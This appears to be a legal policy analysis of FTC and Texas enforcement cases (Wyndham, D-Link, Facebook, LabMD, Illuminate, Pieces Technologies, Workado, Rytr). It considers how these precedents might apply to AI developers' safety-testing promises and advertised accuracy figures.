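Wyndham and the FTC announced a settlement on December 9, 2015, and the district court approved it two days later. For 20 years, Wyndham must run a security program for payment card data and obtain an independent audit each year under the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, the card industry's rules for businesses that accept cards. The auditor must certify that Wyndham treats the hotels' networks, the route the hackers took, as "untrusted". If another breach affects more than 10,000 card numbers, Wyndham must give the FTC an assessment of it.

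If an audit finds full compliance, the FTC treats Wyndham as having met its duty to run a security program until the next audit is due. Wyndham loses this protection if it misleads the auditor, and it must have any significant later change to its practices certified separately. Ropes & Gray noted that no earlier FTC data security order had offered such a safe harbor.

The FTC could offer it because the card industry already had a detailed standard and auditors to check compliance. In a case over AI testing, the nearest equivalent might be the developer's own framework.

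The settlement was otherwise mild. Wyndham paid nothing and, as Mondaq reported in *US Federal Trade Commission and Wyndham Worldwide Settle Closely Watched Cybersecurity Action*, did not admit the allegations. The order covers card data but not the other personal information mentioned in the privacy policy. Ropes & Gray argued that it added little, since the card companies already required large businesses to run such programs and have them audited. Strangely, given how the case began, the order does not restrict what Wyndham can say about its security, although Lilly and Microsoft had both had to agree not to misrepresent theirs. Wyndham remained subject to Section 5 like any other company, but the charge that it broke its security promises, one of the FTC's two, led to neither a ruling nor a remedy.

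### D-Link: security flaws without known victims

The FTC sued Wyndham after customers had lost money, but when it sued D-Link Systems in January 2017, it could not name anyone who had been harmed. D-Link sold internet routers and cameras whose video people could watch remotely, and it advertised "the latest wireless security features" and "the best possible encryption". The FTC alleged that the products had well-known flaws that were easy to prevent, and that some had a built-in login, "guest", that attackers could find out. D-Link had also failed to keep secret the digital key that customers' devices used to check that a software update was genuine. According to WilmerHale's *District Court Dismisses FTC's "Unfairness" Claim Against Internet of Things Manufacturer*, one commissioner, Maureen Ohlhausen, voted against suing.

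In *Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Systems, Inc.* (2017), D-Link argued, as Wyndham had, that the FTC needed to issue standards before it could sue over data security. Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument. He held that an agency may proceed case by case and that requiring the FTC to write rules first would be impractical in such a fast-changing field.

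But Donato dismissed the unfairness charge against D-Link. The FTC had alleged that attackers "could" take over D-Link's devices and then "could" get at people's tax returns and other files. Donato called this "a mere possibility of injury at best". The FTC had not identified a single person whose data or camera an attacker had reached, even though it had investigated thoroughly and said the flaws had existed since 2011. He contrasted this with Wyndham, where the FTC had alleged the theft of data from hundreds of thousands of customers and more than $10.6 million in fraud.

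Donato did not say that the FTC must always wait for a victim. The statute covers practices that are "likely" to cause substantial injury, as the Third Circuit had noted in Wyndham. But six years without a known incident made it just as plausible that the flaws were unlikely to hurt anyone.

Three of the five deception charges survived, and none of them depended on whether anyone had been hacked. One concerned a security policy that D-Link published between December 2013 and September 2015. The FTC quoted specific statements, gave their dates and explained which flaws made them false. D-Link pointed to a disclaimer that it was "up to the reader" to determine whether the document's information was suitable. Donato sharply criticized this as an attempt to "dump on the consumer" the risk that D-Link was wrong or even lying.

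The other two deception charges failed. The FTC had attached a brochure for a home surveillance camera with the word "SECURITY" printed in a corner, and Donato did not think a reasonable buyer would take that as a claim about protection from hackers. Other advertisements were more plausibly misleading, but the FTC had not said when D-Link published them. Donato required dates because he applied the stricter standard that federal courts use for allegations of fraud, under which a plaintiff must state the "who, what, when, where and how" of the misconduct. Salas had doubted that this standard applied to the FTC. Federal courts in California apply it to suits under the state's Unfair Competition Law over misleading statements about a product.

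The FTC had a chance to rewrite the unfairness charge but never amended the complaint. JD Supra's account of the case noted Donato's suggestion that the charge could have survived if the FTC had connected it to D-Link's advertising. On that reasoning, a customer who pays for a secure camera and gets an insecure one has lost something at the time of purchase, even if no one ever hacks it. The FTC had instead told the court that its unfairness charge did not depend on anything D-Link had said.

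D-Link settled in 2019, agreeing to a 20-year program that includes testing its software for flaws before release, with outside assessments every two years. Cause of Action Institute's *Court Approves Consent Agreement in Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Systems* (2019), written by the company's lawyers, emphasized that D-Link paid nothing and that the court made no finding of deception.

### Safety promises broken before anyone is hurt

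If an AI developer skips a test it promised to run, and nobody has yet been hurt, the developer is in much the same position as D-Link, and deception is again the easier charge. The FTC would need to identify the promise, show that it was still in force when the developer released the model, and explain what the developer failed to do. The first two should be easy because safety frameworks are usually dated documents. The third is harder because outsiders can rarely see which tests a company ran or how hard its testers tried.

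The brochure and the security policy also suggest how specific the promise would have to be. A developer's description of itself as a "safety company" is about as vague as the word "SECURITY" on D-Link's brochure. The FTC can check a developer's claim that it tests every new model for help with biological weapons before release. A promise to follow "best practice" in testing is somewhere in between. Salas let the FTC proceed on a similar phrase, but hotels at least had a card industry standard for comparison.

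D-Link's flaws were real and well known but still not enough for an unfairness charge, so a skipped test alone would hardly be enough. The FTC would have a much stronger case if it had internal results showing that the model gave dangerous help, or reports that people had already misused a similar model. A criminal's role in causing the harm would not protect the developer if it could have foreseen that harm, and a developer that publishes a list of the misuses it tests for could hardly claim that it had not foreseen them.

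The Third Circuit's cost-benefit analysis counts the size of a harm as well as its probability, but it would probably not help the FTC further when a disaster is unlikely. The statute requires that a practice be likely to cause substantial injury, and few judges would call a 1 in 10,000 chance likely. This would be a problem for the FTC even if the disaster would cause $100 billion in losses. The expected loss would then be $10 million, about as much as Wyndham's customers and their banks lost to fraud.

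The FTC could also make an argument it declined to make in D-Link, that customers were injured when they paid for a model that was less thoroughly tested than the developer had promised. This argument would be most convincing for a business that asked about testing before signing a contract. It would be weak for people who use a chatbot for free and for anyone who would have paid the same price regardless.

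Fair notice would matter mainly to the unfairness charge. A developer could point out that the FTC had published a guidebook and several similar complaints before the attacks on Wyndham, but has published much less about testing AI models for dangerous abilities. The developer would have more trouble making this argument against a deception charge, since it would be claiming not to have understood a standard it wrote itself.

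## Facebook and LabMD: what an FTC order can and cannot compel

Orders like those against Wyndham, D-Link and Zoom matter only if the FTC can enforce them. Facebook paid $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier order. LabMD, a small medical laboratory, challenged the order against it, and in 2018 a federal appeals court threw that order out as too vague to enforce. The FTC had used much the same wording in its orders since the Microsoft case.

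### Facebook and the price of a second violation

In August 2012 the FTC finalized an order against Facebook (now Meta), settling charges that the company had broken its privacy promises. Facebook paid nothing, because the FTC cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. The order banned Facebook from misrepresenting how private or secure users' information was, or how widely it shared that information. It also required Facebook to have a reasonable privacy program.

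The ban added little to Facebook's duties, since Section 5 already prohibited deception, but from then on every misleading statement about privacy could bring a civil penalty.

Most of the FTC's later charges concerned apps. When someone used an app on Facebook, its developer could also collect data about that person's friends. According to the FTC, this happened even to friends who had chosen the most restrictive sharing settings, unless they had also opted out on a separate page of app settings. Facebook added a warning about this to its main "Privacy Settings" page in May 2012. It removed the warning four months after the order became final and kept sharing the data.

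In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop letting developers collect data about users' friends. It privately told developers with existing apps that they could continue for another year, and the FTC alleged that some sharing went on until at least June 2018. The FTC also alleged that Facebook gave developers access without screening them, and that it often based its punishment of those who broke its rules on how much money it made from them. According to the FTC, this breached Facebook's duty to run a reasonable privacy program.

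Facebook settled in July 2019 and agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty. This was almost 20 times the largest penalty any authority in the world had previously imposed over privacy or data security, but only about 9% of the company's 2018 revenue. The money went to the U.S. Treasury, as the law requires, not to users.

A new 20-year order made specific people at Facebook responsible for privacy. A committee of independent directors oversees privacy, and the company must review every new product for privacy risks before launch. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must certify every quarter that the privacy program complies with the order, and he personally faces civil and criminal penalties if he certifies falsely.

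The commissioners approved the settlement three to two. Chopra and Slaughter, who later dissented in the Zoom case, voted against it. Consumer Reports (2019) welcomed the action but called it "not enough to make a real difference", and urged Congress to give the FTC more authority and resources. Meta and the FTC still disagree about who controls the order. According to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, a lawyer for Meta argued in November 2026 that the federal court in Washington has exclusive jurisdiction over it.

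Twitter went through the same two steps. A 2011 order banned it from misrepresenting its privacy and security practices. In 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million to settle the FTC's allegations that it had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, then let advertisers use that information to target them.

States can often skip the first step. In October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion under the state's consumer protection law, as reported in ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026). That is five times the FTC's penalty, and the state did not need an earlier order to get it. The jury found that Meta had lied willfully on 26 occasions, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*, but it counted 43,899,720 violations. That is about 1.7 million for each lie, in a state of roughly 2.1 million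 people, so the count presumably followed the number of users. At up to $5,000 each, a figure given by Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, the maximum was $219.5 billion, which the judge reduced. (SB 53 also allows penalties for a first breach.)

### LabMD: an order too vague to enforce

LabMD tested patients' samples for cancer. In about 2005 someone, probably the billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's work computer, against company policy. LimeWire let its millions of users browse and download one another's shared files, and the billing manager had shared the "My Documents" folder. From July 2007 this folder contained a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and test codes of 9,300 people.

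In February 2008 the data security company Tiversa downloaded the file and then offered to sell LabMD help with the leak. Tiversa falsely claimed that the file was spreading across file-sharing networks. LabMD declined the offer and removed LimeWire. In 2009 Tiversa arranged for the file to reach the FTC.

The FTC charged LabMD only with unfairness, so the case did not depend on anything the laboratory had promised. The complaint listed general shortcomings, such as inadequate training, out-of-date operating systems and a lack of penetration tests (attempts to break into one's own network to find weaknesses). An administrative law judge dismissed the case because the FTC had not proved that anyone had suffered substantial injury or was likely to. In 2016 the commissioners reversed that decision because they considered the exposure of medical information a harm in itself. LabMD had closed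 by then, but they ordered it to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with safeguards "appropriate to" its size, its activities and the sensitivity of the data.

LabMD appealed, and in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) the Eleventh Circuit threw out the order, although it assumed for the sake of argument that the laboratory's poor security had been an unfair practice. The judges held that an order backed by civil penalties must be specific. This one required LabMD to replace its whole security program with one that met an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness", without prohibiting any particular practice.

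To show the problem, the judges imagined the FTC going to court to enforce the order, claiming that LabMD's program lacks some measure x (for example, yearly penetration tests). LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program does not need x, and the FTC's expert testifies that it does. Nothing in the order settles the question, so the FTC cannot prove a violation. If the court ordered LabMD to adopt x anyway, it would be rewriting the order during a hearing about whether LabMD had obeyed it. The FTC could then come back for y and z, until the court was in effect running the company.

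This scenario is a little unfair to the FTC, since judges routinely choose between rival experts in negligence cases. But a negligence defendant pays for past harm after a full trial, whereas the Eleventh Circuit was imagining a contempt hearing, where the FTC must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the company violated a command in the order.

The court also described an order that it would probably have upheld. If the FTC had limited its complaint to LimeWire, it could have ordered LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized programs.

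The ruling is consistent with Wyndham, in which the Third Circuit held that a company has fair notice if it can foresee that a court could find its conduct unlawful, because the two cases concern different stages of enforcement. A company that loses a first case under Section 5 usually gets an order and no fine, so a general standard gives it enough warning. Once the order is in place, each violation can lead to a fine, so the company needs to know exactly what counts as a violation.

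Suppose a landlord's staircase collapses. A court can easily find that the landlord failed to keep the building reasonably safe. But if the court then ordered the landlord to "keep the building reasonably safe" or pay $50,000 a day, the landlord would have to guess whether the order covered the lighting, locks and handrails. If the court instead ordered the landlord to replace the staircase by June, the landlord would know what the order required.

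The 2012 Facebook order banned misrepresentation and required the company to run a reasonable privacy program. Such a ban is fairly easy to enforce, because a court can compare what the company said with what it did. The privacy program requirement, however, resembles the wording the court rejected in LabMD. Because Facebook settled, no judge had to decide whether the FTC could have collected penalties for breaching that requirement.

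An order against an AI developer would run into the same problem if it required "adequate" testing for dangerous abilities. The two sides' experts would disagree about how much elicitation was adequate, and under LabMD the FTC would lose. An order to run certain named tests before each release, with the model given search tools and a set number of attempts, would be much easier to enforce. The developer's own framework might supply those details if it is specific enough.

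### How the FTC rewrote its orders

LabMD cast doubt on whether most of the FTC's existing data security orders could be enforced, because they had similar requirements (Debevoise, *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal*, 2018). The ruling binds only federal courts in the Eleventh Circuit (Alabama, Florida and Georgia), but a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so a national company could choose that one.

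The FTC changed its standard order in 2019. Smith (2020), then head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, described the changes in *New and improved FTC data security orders*. The new orders named specific safeguards to address the failings in each complaint and required assessors to cite evidence for their conclusions. They also introduced terms that Zoom later had to accept, including FTC approval of the outside assessor and a yearly certification by a senior manager.

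Milch and Bieler (2020), in *A New Decade and New Cybersecurity Orders at the FTC*, noticed that the word "reasonable" had almost vanished from the security requirements, a change Smith had not mentioned. The new orders listed what a company must do "at a minimum". Milch and Bieler argued that this was hardly clearer, because a company still could not tell what else the FTC might demand. If the FTC did demand more, it would have to justify that in court, most likely by calling it reasonable, and rival experts would again dispute what was reasonable.

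They also doubted that a court would often get the chance to say so. Every FTC cybersecurity order since 2002 except LabMD's had come from a settlement, and companies that settle routinely waive their right to appeal.

The order against Illuminate Education, which sells software to schools, is a recent example. A hacker obtained the personal data of 10.1 million students, including health information. GovTech's *FTC Orders Illuminate to Improve Security, Limit Data Retention* (2026) dates the breach to around December 2021 and January 2022. The FTC alleged that one of Illuminate's vendors had warned the company about security flaws almost two years earlier. Illuminate had claimed to protect students' data and promised to tell schools promptly about any breach, but according to the FTC it did neither.

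The FTC's *In the Matter of Illuminate Education, Inc.*, issued on June 5, 2026, settled these charges without an admission or a payment. Among other things, Illuminate must:

- encrypt its databases of student information;
- make staff prove their identity in a second way when they log in to those databases, using a method that resists phishing and does not rely on phone calls or text messages;
- end an employee's access to data within 30 days after the employee stops needing it;
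- scan its networks for vulnerabilities every four months and run a penetration test every year;
- delete data it does not need within 90 days, and publish a schedule for deleting the rest.

For most of these requirements, a judge could tell from Illuminate's records whether it had met them. If it skipped a yearly penetration test, it could not find an expert to say that it had complied. Other terms are looser, such as those requiring "properly configured firewalls" and enough qualified staff to manage its risks, and the whole list still begins with "at a minimum". A court that followed LabMD would probably enforce the scanning schedule but hesitate to enforce the staffing requirement.

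The FTC can also tighten an order before it becomes final. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026), the group's comments strengthened the limits on what data Illuminate may keep. But the order lasts only 10 years, and the FTC's policy had long been 20, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders* notes.

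The order handles Illuminate's promise to notify schools differently. It bans Illuminate from misrepresenting how quickly it will tell schools about a breach, but sets no deadline, so Illuminate can still choose its own. If it promises to notify schools within three days and takes three months, it now risks civil penalties. The FTC could similarly ban an AI developer from misrepresenting how it tests its models. That would avoid the problem in LabMD, because the developer would have written the standard itself, but it would also give the developer a reason to promise less.

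### Whether orders change what companies do

There is little direct evidence that FTC orders make companies behave better. In support of the new certification rules, Smith cited a study that linked having a technology executive in top management to a 35% lower probability of reported security breaches. But the study did not look at companies under FTC orders, and companies that give such executives a senior role may well care more about security to begin with.

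Facebook's record under its 2012 order is discouraging. According to the FTC, it removed an accurate warning within months of promising not to mislead people. The New Mexico jury's findings cover statements made between 2010 and 2021, according to *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $25 billion* (2026). Some of those statements came after the 2018 revelation that the data company Cambridge Analytica had harvested information about millions of Facebook users. By then, the 2012 order already prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices.

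Facebook may not be typical, though, because the public hears about an order when a company breaks it and much less about companies that quietly comply. Microsoft, for example, began security reviews of its code changes after its order. Nobody knows what Facebook would have done without an order. The order's ban on misrepresentation let the FTC collect $5 billion after Facebook broke it, but the safest conclusion is probably that the ban did not by itself stop misrepresentation by a company that earned a great deal from sharing data.

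The company chooses and pays the outside assessor, which weakens the assessments. Critics of the older orders complained that an assessor could largely accept what managers said about their own program. Facebook had an outside assessor under the 2012 order, but the data sharing that the FTC objected to continued for years.

The FTC has since tried to close this gap. According to Fenwick's *FTC Toughening Stance on Data Security*, assessors must now look for gaps in a company's program, and the company may not mislead them. Illuminate's assessor, like Zoom's, may not rely primarily on managers' assertions. The assessor must also identify the documents, samples and interviews behind each finding, explain why that evidence is sufficient, and state how many hours each team member worked. The FTC can demand the underlying documents, and the assessor cannot refuse by claiming confidentiality or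 attorney-client privilege.

Someone assessing an AI developer's safety tests would need at least this much access. An assessor can use a log to confirm that Illuminate scanned its network in March, and could use one to confirm that a developer ran its biology test, but not to find out how hard the testers tried. To judge that, the assessor would have to read the model's attempts or rerun the test, and for a rerun the order would have to grant access to the model.

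## Pieces Technologies and Workado: accuracy figures claimed for AI products

Companies often publish accuracy figures for their AI products. Customers can rarely check these figures before they buy, so they depend on the seller to have measured accuracy properly. In 2024 the Texas attorney general challenged the error rates that Pieces Technologies advertised for software that writes medical summaries. In 2025 the FTC challenged the 98% accuracy that Workado claimed for a tool that detects AI-written text. Both companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, and no court ruled on whether their claims were accurate.

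The results of an AI developer's safety tests are similar, because the developer usually chooses the test, grades the answers and publishes the score.

### The error rates Pieces advertised

Pieces, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that reads a patient's electronic record and drafts a summary of the patient's condition and treatment for staff. AI systems that do this sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state something with no basis in the record. MDedge gives the example of a system that wrote "no known drug allergies" about patients who had drug allergies.

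Pieces Technologies (2023) announced in August that its software had written more than a million summaries in seven months, for over 72,000 hospital patients, with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%. By November the company was advertising a rate 100 times lower. Pieces Technologies' *Pieces Pioneers "Sculpted AI" for Health Systems using Amazon Bedrock* (2023) put the "observed severe hallucination rate" at less than 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

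Pieces did not explain the change in either announcement. The two figures don't contradict each other, since a rate below 0.001% is also below 0.1%, and the chief executive had said in August that the error rate was improving rapidly. But the difference is large in practice. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces later announced it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. Up to about 5,400 of those could contain a severe hallucination at the August rate, compared with about 54 at the November rate.

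When Pieces announced the November rate, it also said that it had incorporated Amazon's AI services and would tailor its software to individual hospitals, specialties and physicians. Some of the summaries behind the figure may therefore have come from earlier versions of the software, and an average across all customers may not hold for any one of them.

In August Pieces had compared its rate with studies that found serious factual errors in as many as 10% of patients' medical records. The comparison could easily mislead a reader into thinking the AI was 100 times more reliable than the people who write those records, because the studies counted errors already in the records, while Pieces counted errors that the AI added. If a doctor entered the wrong diagnosis and the AI copied it, the summary would be wrong without containing a hallucination.

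### How Pieces measured them

A Pieces spokesperson described the method to Healthcare Dive. Pieces selected summaries at random, and a second, "adversarial" AI system compared them with the medical records and flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviewed the flagged summaries, decided whether the errors were severe and corrected them.

Random selection stopped the company from testing only easy cases. But the physician reviewed only what the second AI had flagged, so any error the second AI missed was not counted. Suppose that 100,000 summaries contain 100 severe hallucinations, the second AI flags 40 of them, and the physician agrees that 20 are severe. The company would report a rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the true rate.

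If severe hallucinations were common, poor screening alone would be unlikely to explain the low reported rate. At a true rate of 0.1%, the second AI would have to miss more than 99 of every 100 severe hallucinations to bring the reported rate below 0.001%. A narrow definition of "severe" could lower the rate much more easily.

Pieces had to write that definition itself. It said that no industry-wide system existed for classifying hallucinations in summaries of hospital care, and that its own had taken several years to build. Some grading by severity is sensible. Reiter (2025) points out in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* that a false statement that a patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong care, while a false statement that the patient's wife was vomiting probably would not. But a company that chooses which false statements are serious enough to count largely determines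 its own error rate.

A trial of another system shows how many errors a hallucination rate can miss. Physicians at Stanford (2026) gave feedback on 100 AI-written summaries and found hallucinations in only 2%, but inaccuracies in 20% and omissions in 25%. In the only summary that a physician rated as likely to cause moderate harm, the AI reported that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but omitted that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and was taking the new drug to prevent an unrelated problem. A hallucination rate would normally not count this omission. Independent reviewers later decided that the same summary posed no risk, so even doctors can disagree about severity.

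An error rate also depends on whether it counts sentences or whole summaries. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. The clinicians judged 44% of those significant, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. That is about 0.65% of sentences, but if errors fell at random, a 20-sentence summary would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one significant hallucination. The AI company Mendel found in 2024 that almost every summary by two leading models of the time contained a hallucination of some type. Mendel develops software that detects hallucinations, so it had a commercial reason to look for them.

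None of these results shows that Pieces's figure was wrong. They come from different systems, and they range from under 1% to nearly 100% mainly because the researchers counted different things. A hospital that saw only "less than 0.001%" could not have known how Pieces's definition compared with the ones these researchers used.

A rate as low as one in 100,000 is also very hard to demonstrate. If that were the true rate, a random sample of 100,000 summaries would contain no severe hallucinations about 37% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000, a company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. In a study by Mendel and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to check one summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern*.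 At that speed, 300,000 summaries would take one clinician about 230 years of full-time work. Checking only for severe errors would be much quicker, but at five minutes per summary it would still take more than 12 years.

Pieces therefore had a good reason to let a second AI do most of the checking. But its advertised rate then depended on how many severe errors the second AI could find, and a company can measure that only by having people check some of the summaries the AI did not flag.

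Pieces also promised low error rates in its contracts, which makes its claim stronger than ordinary advertising. But Pieces audited that guarantee through its own program, SafeRead, so a hospital that wanted to enforce it would presumably have had to start with the company's own count of errors.

### What Texas alleged and what Pieces agreed to

Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, investigated Pieces under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, the state's counterpart to Section 5. Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one per 100,000. The two limits are equal, and a hospital could not tell from the figures alone how a critical hallucination differed from a severe one.

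Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies on September 18, 2024. In his press release (2024), he said the company's accuracy metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about how accurate and safe its products were. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the products.

Paxton did not give a competing error rate or explain what was wrong with the company's method. Pieces said his office conducted an interview and examined extensive documents on the company's classification system, calculations and supporting evidence. The office did not answer when Healthcare Dive asked how it had investigated. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the state thought Pieces had miscounted or had defined a severe hallucination too narrowly. *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel,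 2024) suggested that the office was especially suspicious of figures that looked extremely good.

The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance. Under Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 17.58*, the state must file such an agreement with a district court, which has to approve it. Texas filed this one in late August 2024, and approval was still pending when Rangel wrote on September 20. The agreement was to last until 2029, and it required Pieces to:

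- define any accuracy metric it uses in marketing and explain how it calculated the figure, in a way that an ordinary person would notice and understand;
- avoid false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims about how accurate, reliable or effective its products are, or about how it measures this;
- tell current and future customers about harmful uses or misuses of its products that it knows of or could reasonably discover;
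- notify its directors and employees of the agreement;
- accept monitoring by the state.

Pieces could ask to end the agreement after one year. It paid nothing, although the Texas statute allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing and accused Paxton of misrepresenting the agreement. In a statement reproduced in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company said the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucination rates and did not mention the safety of its products. It also repeated that there was no industry standard for it to follow.

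This is a reasonable defense of Pieces' decision to write its own definition, but it also makes the disclosure duty more necessary. Zoom's customers could assume that "end-to-end encryption" had its usual meaning, and the FTC could hold Zoom to it. "Severe hallucination" had no usual meaning, so a hospital could not know what Pieces was claiming unless Pieces explained it.

The disclosure duty is modest because Texas did not set a maximum error rate or tell Pieces what to count as severe. Pieces could keep its definition and its second AI as long as it described them. But Texas can hold Pieces to a disclosed method much more easily than to an undisclosed one. If Pieces stated that a physician reviews every flagged summary, for example, and then published a rate without that review, its statement would be false. Texas could prove that from the company's records without arguing over what "severe"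 should mean.

The same duty would be useful for AI developers' safety tests. A developer that reports a low score on a test of biological weapons knowledge would have to state how many attempts the model had at each question, which tools it could use, and who graded the answers. Sellers of medical software have a reason to make accuracy tests easy because buyers want high scores. When the test is for a dangerous ability, the developer benefits from a low score, and therefore from a test that doesn't bring out the model's full ability.

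### Workado's 98 percent

The FTC had a stronger case against Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, because it could compare the advertised accuracy with a test result. Workado sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI system had written a text, and advertised 98% accuracy on text from programs including ChatGPT and Claude. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), testing showed that the tool's underlying model correctly classified only about 53% of non-academic AI-generated text.

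Workado had not built or trained the model. The FTC's complaint identified it as a detector of academic text that anyone could download from Hugging Face. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* reports that the model's developers trained it on abstracts of scholarly articles, and gives the test result as 53.2%. Workado claimed that the tool had learned from blogs, Wikipedia and essays. Workado had never tested whether the tool was equally accurate on marketing copy and other plain text, which its customers usually submitted.

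If a publisher ran 100 AI-written blog posts through the detector, the tool would miss two at the advertised accuracy of 98% and 47 at the tested accuracy of 53%. The website also offered to make AI text "undetectable", so some customers may have used the tool to check whether their own AI-written marketing would pass as human. The tool would have falsely reassured them about nearly half of their articles.

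Chris Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in the agency's announcement that the product "did no better than a coin toss". The agency described the 53% there as accuracy on "general-purpose content", but its formal analysis described it as accuracy on AI-generated text. If the second description is correct, the figure measures how much AI-generated text the tool caught but not how often it mistook human writing for AI, and the coin-toss comparison depends on both.

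In a batch of 50 AI-written and 50 human-written articles, the tool would catch about 27 of the AI-written ones and miss 23. If it also wrongly flagged 27 of the human-written ones, it would do no better than chance. If it wrongly flagged only one, a customer could trust its "AI" verdicts, but about a third of its "human" verdicts would be wrong. Readers need the test conditions to interpret the FTC's figure, as they do for Workado's.

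This doesn't justify Workado's claim, which is incompatible with missing nearly half of all AI-written text. The FTC charged that the 98% figure was false, misleading or unsubstantiated. Under the substantiation doctrine, it did not need to prove the figure false, only that Workado lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim. Even a 98% score on scholarly abstracts would not have been adequate evidence, because Workado advertised the tool for all kinds of text.

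A literally true accuracy figure can mislead when it comes from a narrow sample that the seller doesn't mention. A seller whose detector identifies 98 of 100 AI-written abstracts could truthfully advertise it as "98% accurate on scholarly abstracts." If the seller omits "on scholarly abstracts," customers will assume the figure applies to the texts they plan to submit.

The FTC approved the final order by 3 votes to 0. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* gives the date as August 28, 2025. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order*. The order covers any product that claims to detect AI-generated or AI-altered text, images or video, and most of it lasts 20 years. Workado may not make claims about how well such a product works unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time. It must keep that evidence, email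 eligible customers about the settlement, and report to the FTC on its compliance. The FTC did not list a payment among the terms.

Another provision resembles the Texas requirement that Pieces explain its metric. Within a day of making a claim about how well a product works, Workado must describe the supporting evidence on the product's web pages, which gives customers and competitors something to check. In practice, this description should include much of the same information as Pieces' explanation.

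The requirement for "competent and reliable evidence" is less exact. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) noted that the standards for such evidence were still developing for AI products and would probably require information about how a company had trained and tested its model. The FTC would have little trouble penalizing Workado for another claim of 98% accuracy that its tests contradicted. But if the company based the claim on 200 sample texts and the FTC thought it needed 2,000, a court might find the order as hard to enforce as the one thrown out in LabMD.

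### Rytr and the limits of the FTC's retreat

In December 2025 the FTC set aside its consent order against another AI company, Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. The FTC had sued Rytr in September 2024, as part of an enforcement campaign called "Operation AI Comply", over a feature that wrote customer reviews and testimonials. The order banned Rytr from offering any AI service that generates reviews.

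The FTC was concerned that customers would post the reviews as if they were real. It had not accused Rytr of lying about its own product. Part of the case rested on "means and instrumentalities" liability, which can make a company liable for giving others the tools to deceive. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* recounts that dissenting commissioners argued at the time that this theory did not fit the case.

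On December 22, 2025, the FTC set the order aside. Its only two sitting commissioners, both Republicans, voted in favor, and the other three seats were vacant. The FTC said that the facts in the complaint did not show a violation of Section 5 and that the order placed an undue burden on innovation in a young industry. The agency thought it wrong to condemn a technology because somebody might misuse it, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). Rytr agreed to the reversal.

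The decision came out of the July 2025 AI Action Plan, in which the Trump administration told the FTC to review its existing orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or drop those that unduly burden AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the decision as the agency's first action under the plan.

The retreat does not seem to extend to false claims about what a product can do. The FTC said in the same announcement that it would continue to act against companies that deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI, and it had finalized the Workado order about a month after the plan came out. Workado had made a specific claim to its customers and the FTC had evidence against that claim, while the case against Rytr depended on what Rytr's customers might do.

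For an AI developer, this suggests that a false statement about test results is still risky, while releasing a model that others could misuse is much less likely to lead to an FTC case. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* expects the agency to require evidence of consumer harm before it charges a company with unfairness. That would make an unfairness charge over a skipped safety test even harder to bring than it was after D-Link.

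The Rytr case also shows that a consent order can end early. The FTC set aside the order after about a year. An order may be meant to last 10 or 20 years, but a new majority of commissioners can decide that the original case was a mistake, and the company has every reason to agree. An order against a developer over its safety claims would face the same risk each time control of the agency changed.

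### How far Texas takes the idea

The Texas attorney general's office now reads the statute it used against Pieces more broadly, according to Bracewell and Syed (2026) in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*. On that reading, the state can sue over a deceptive statement, even an old or obscure one, whether or not any consumer saw it, relied on it or suffered harm. Bracewell and Syed cite the state's suit against Roblox, the online gaming platform, as an example, and warn that Texas could compare any of a technology company's public statements with what the company actually does.

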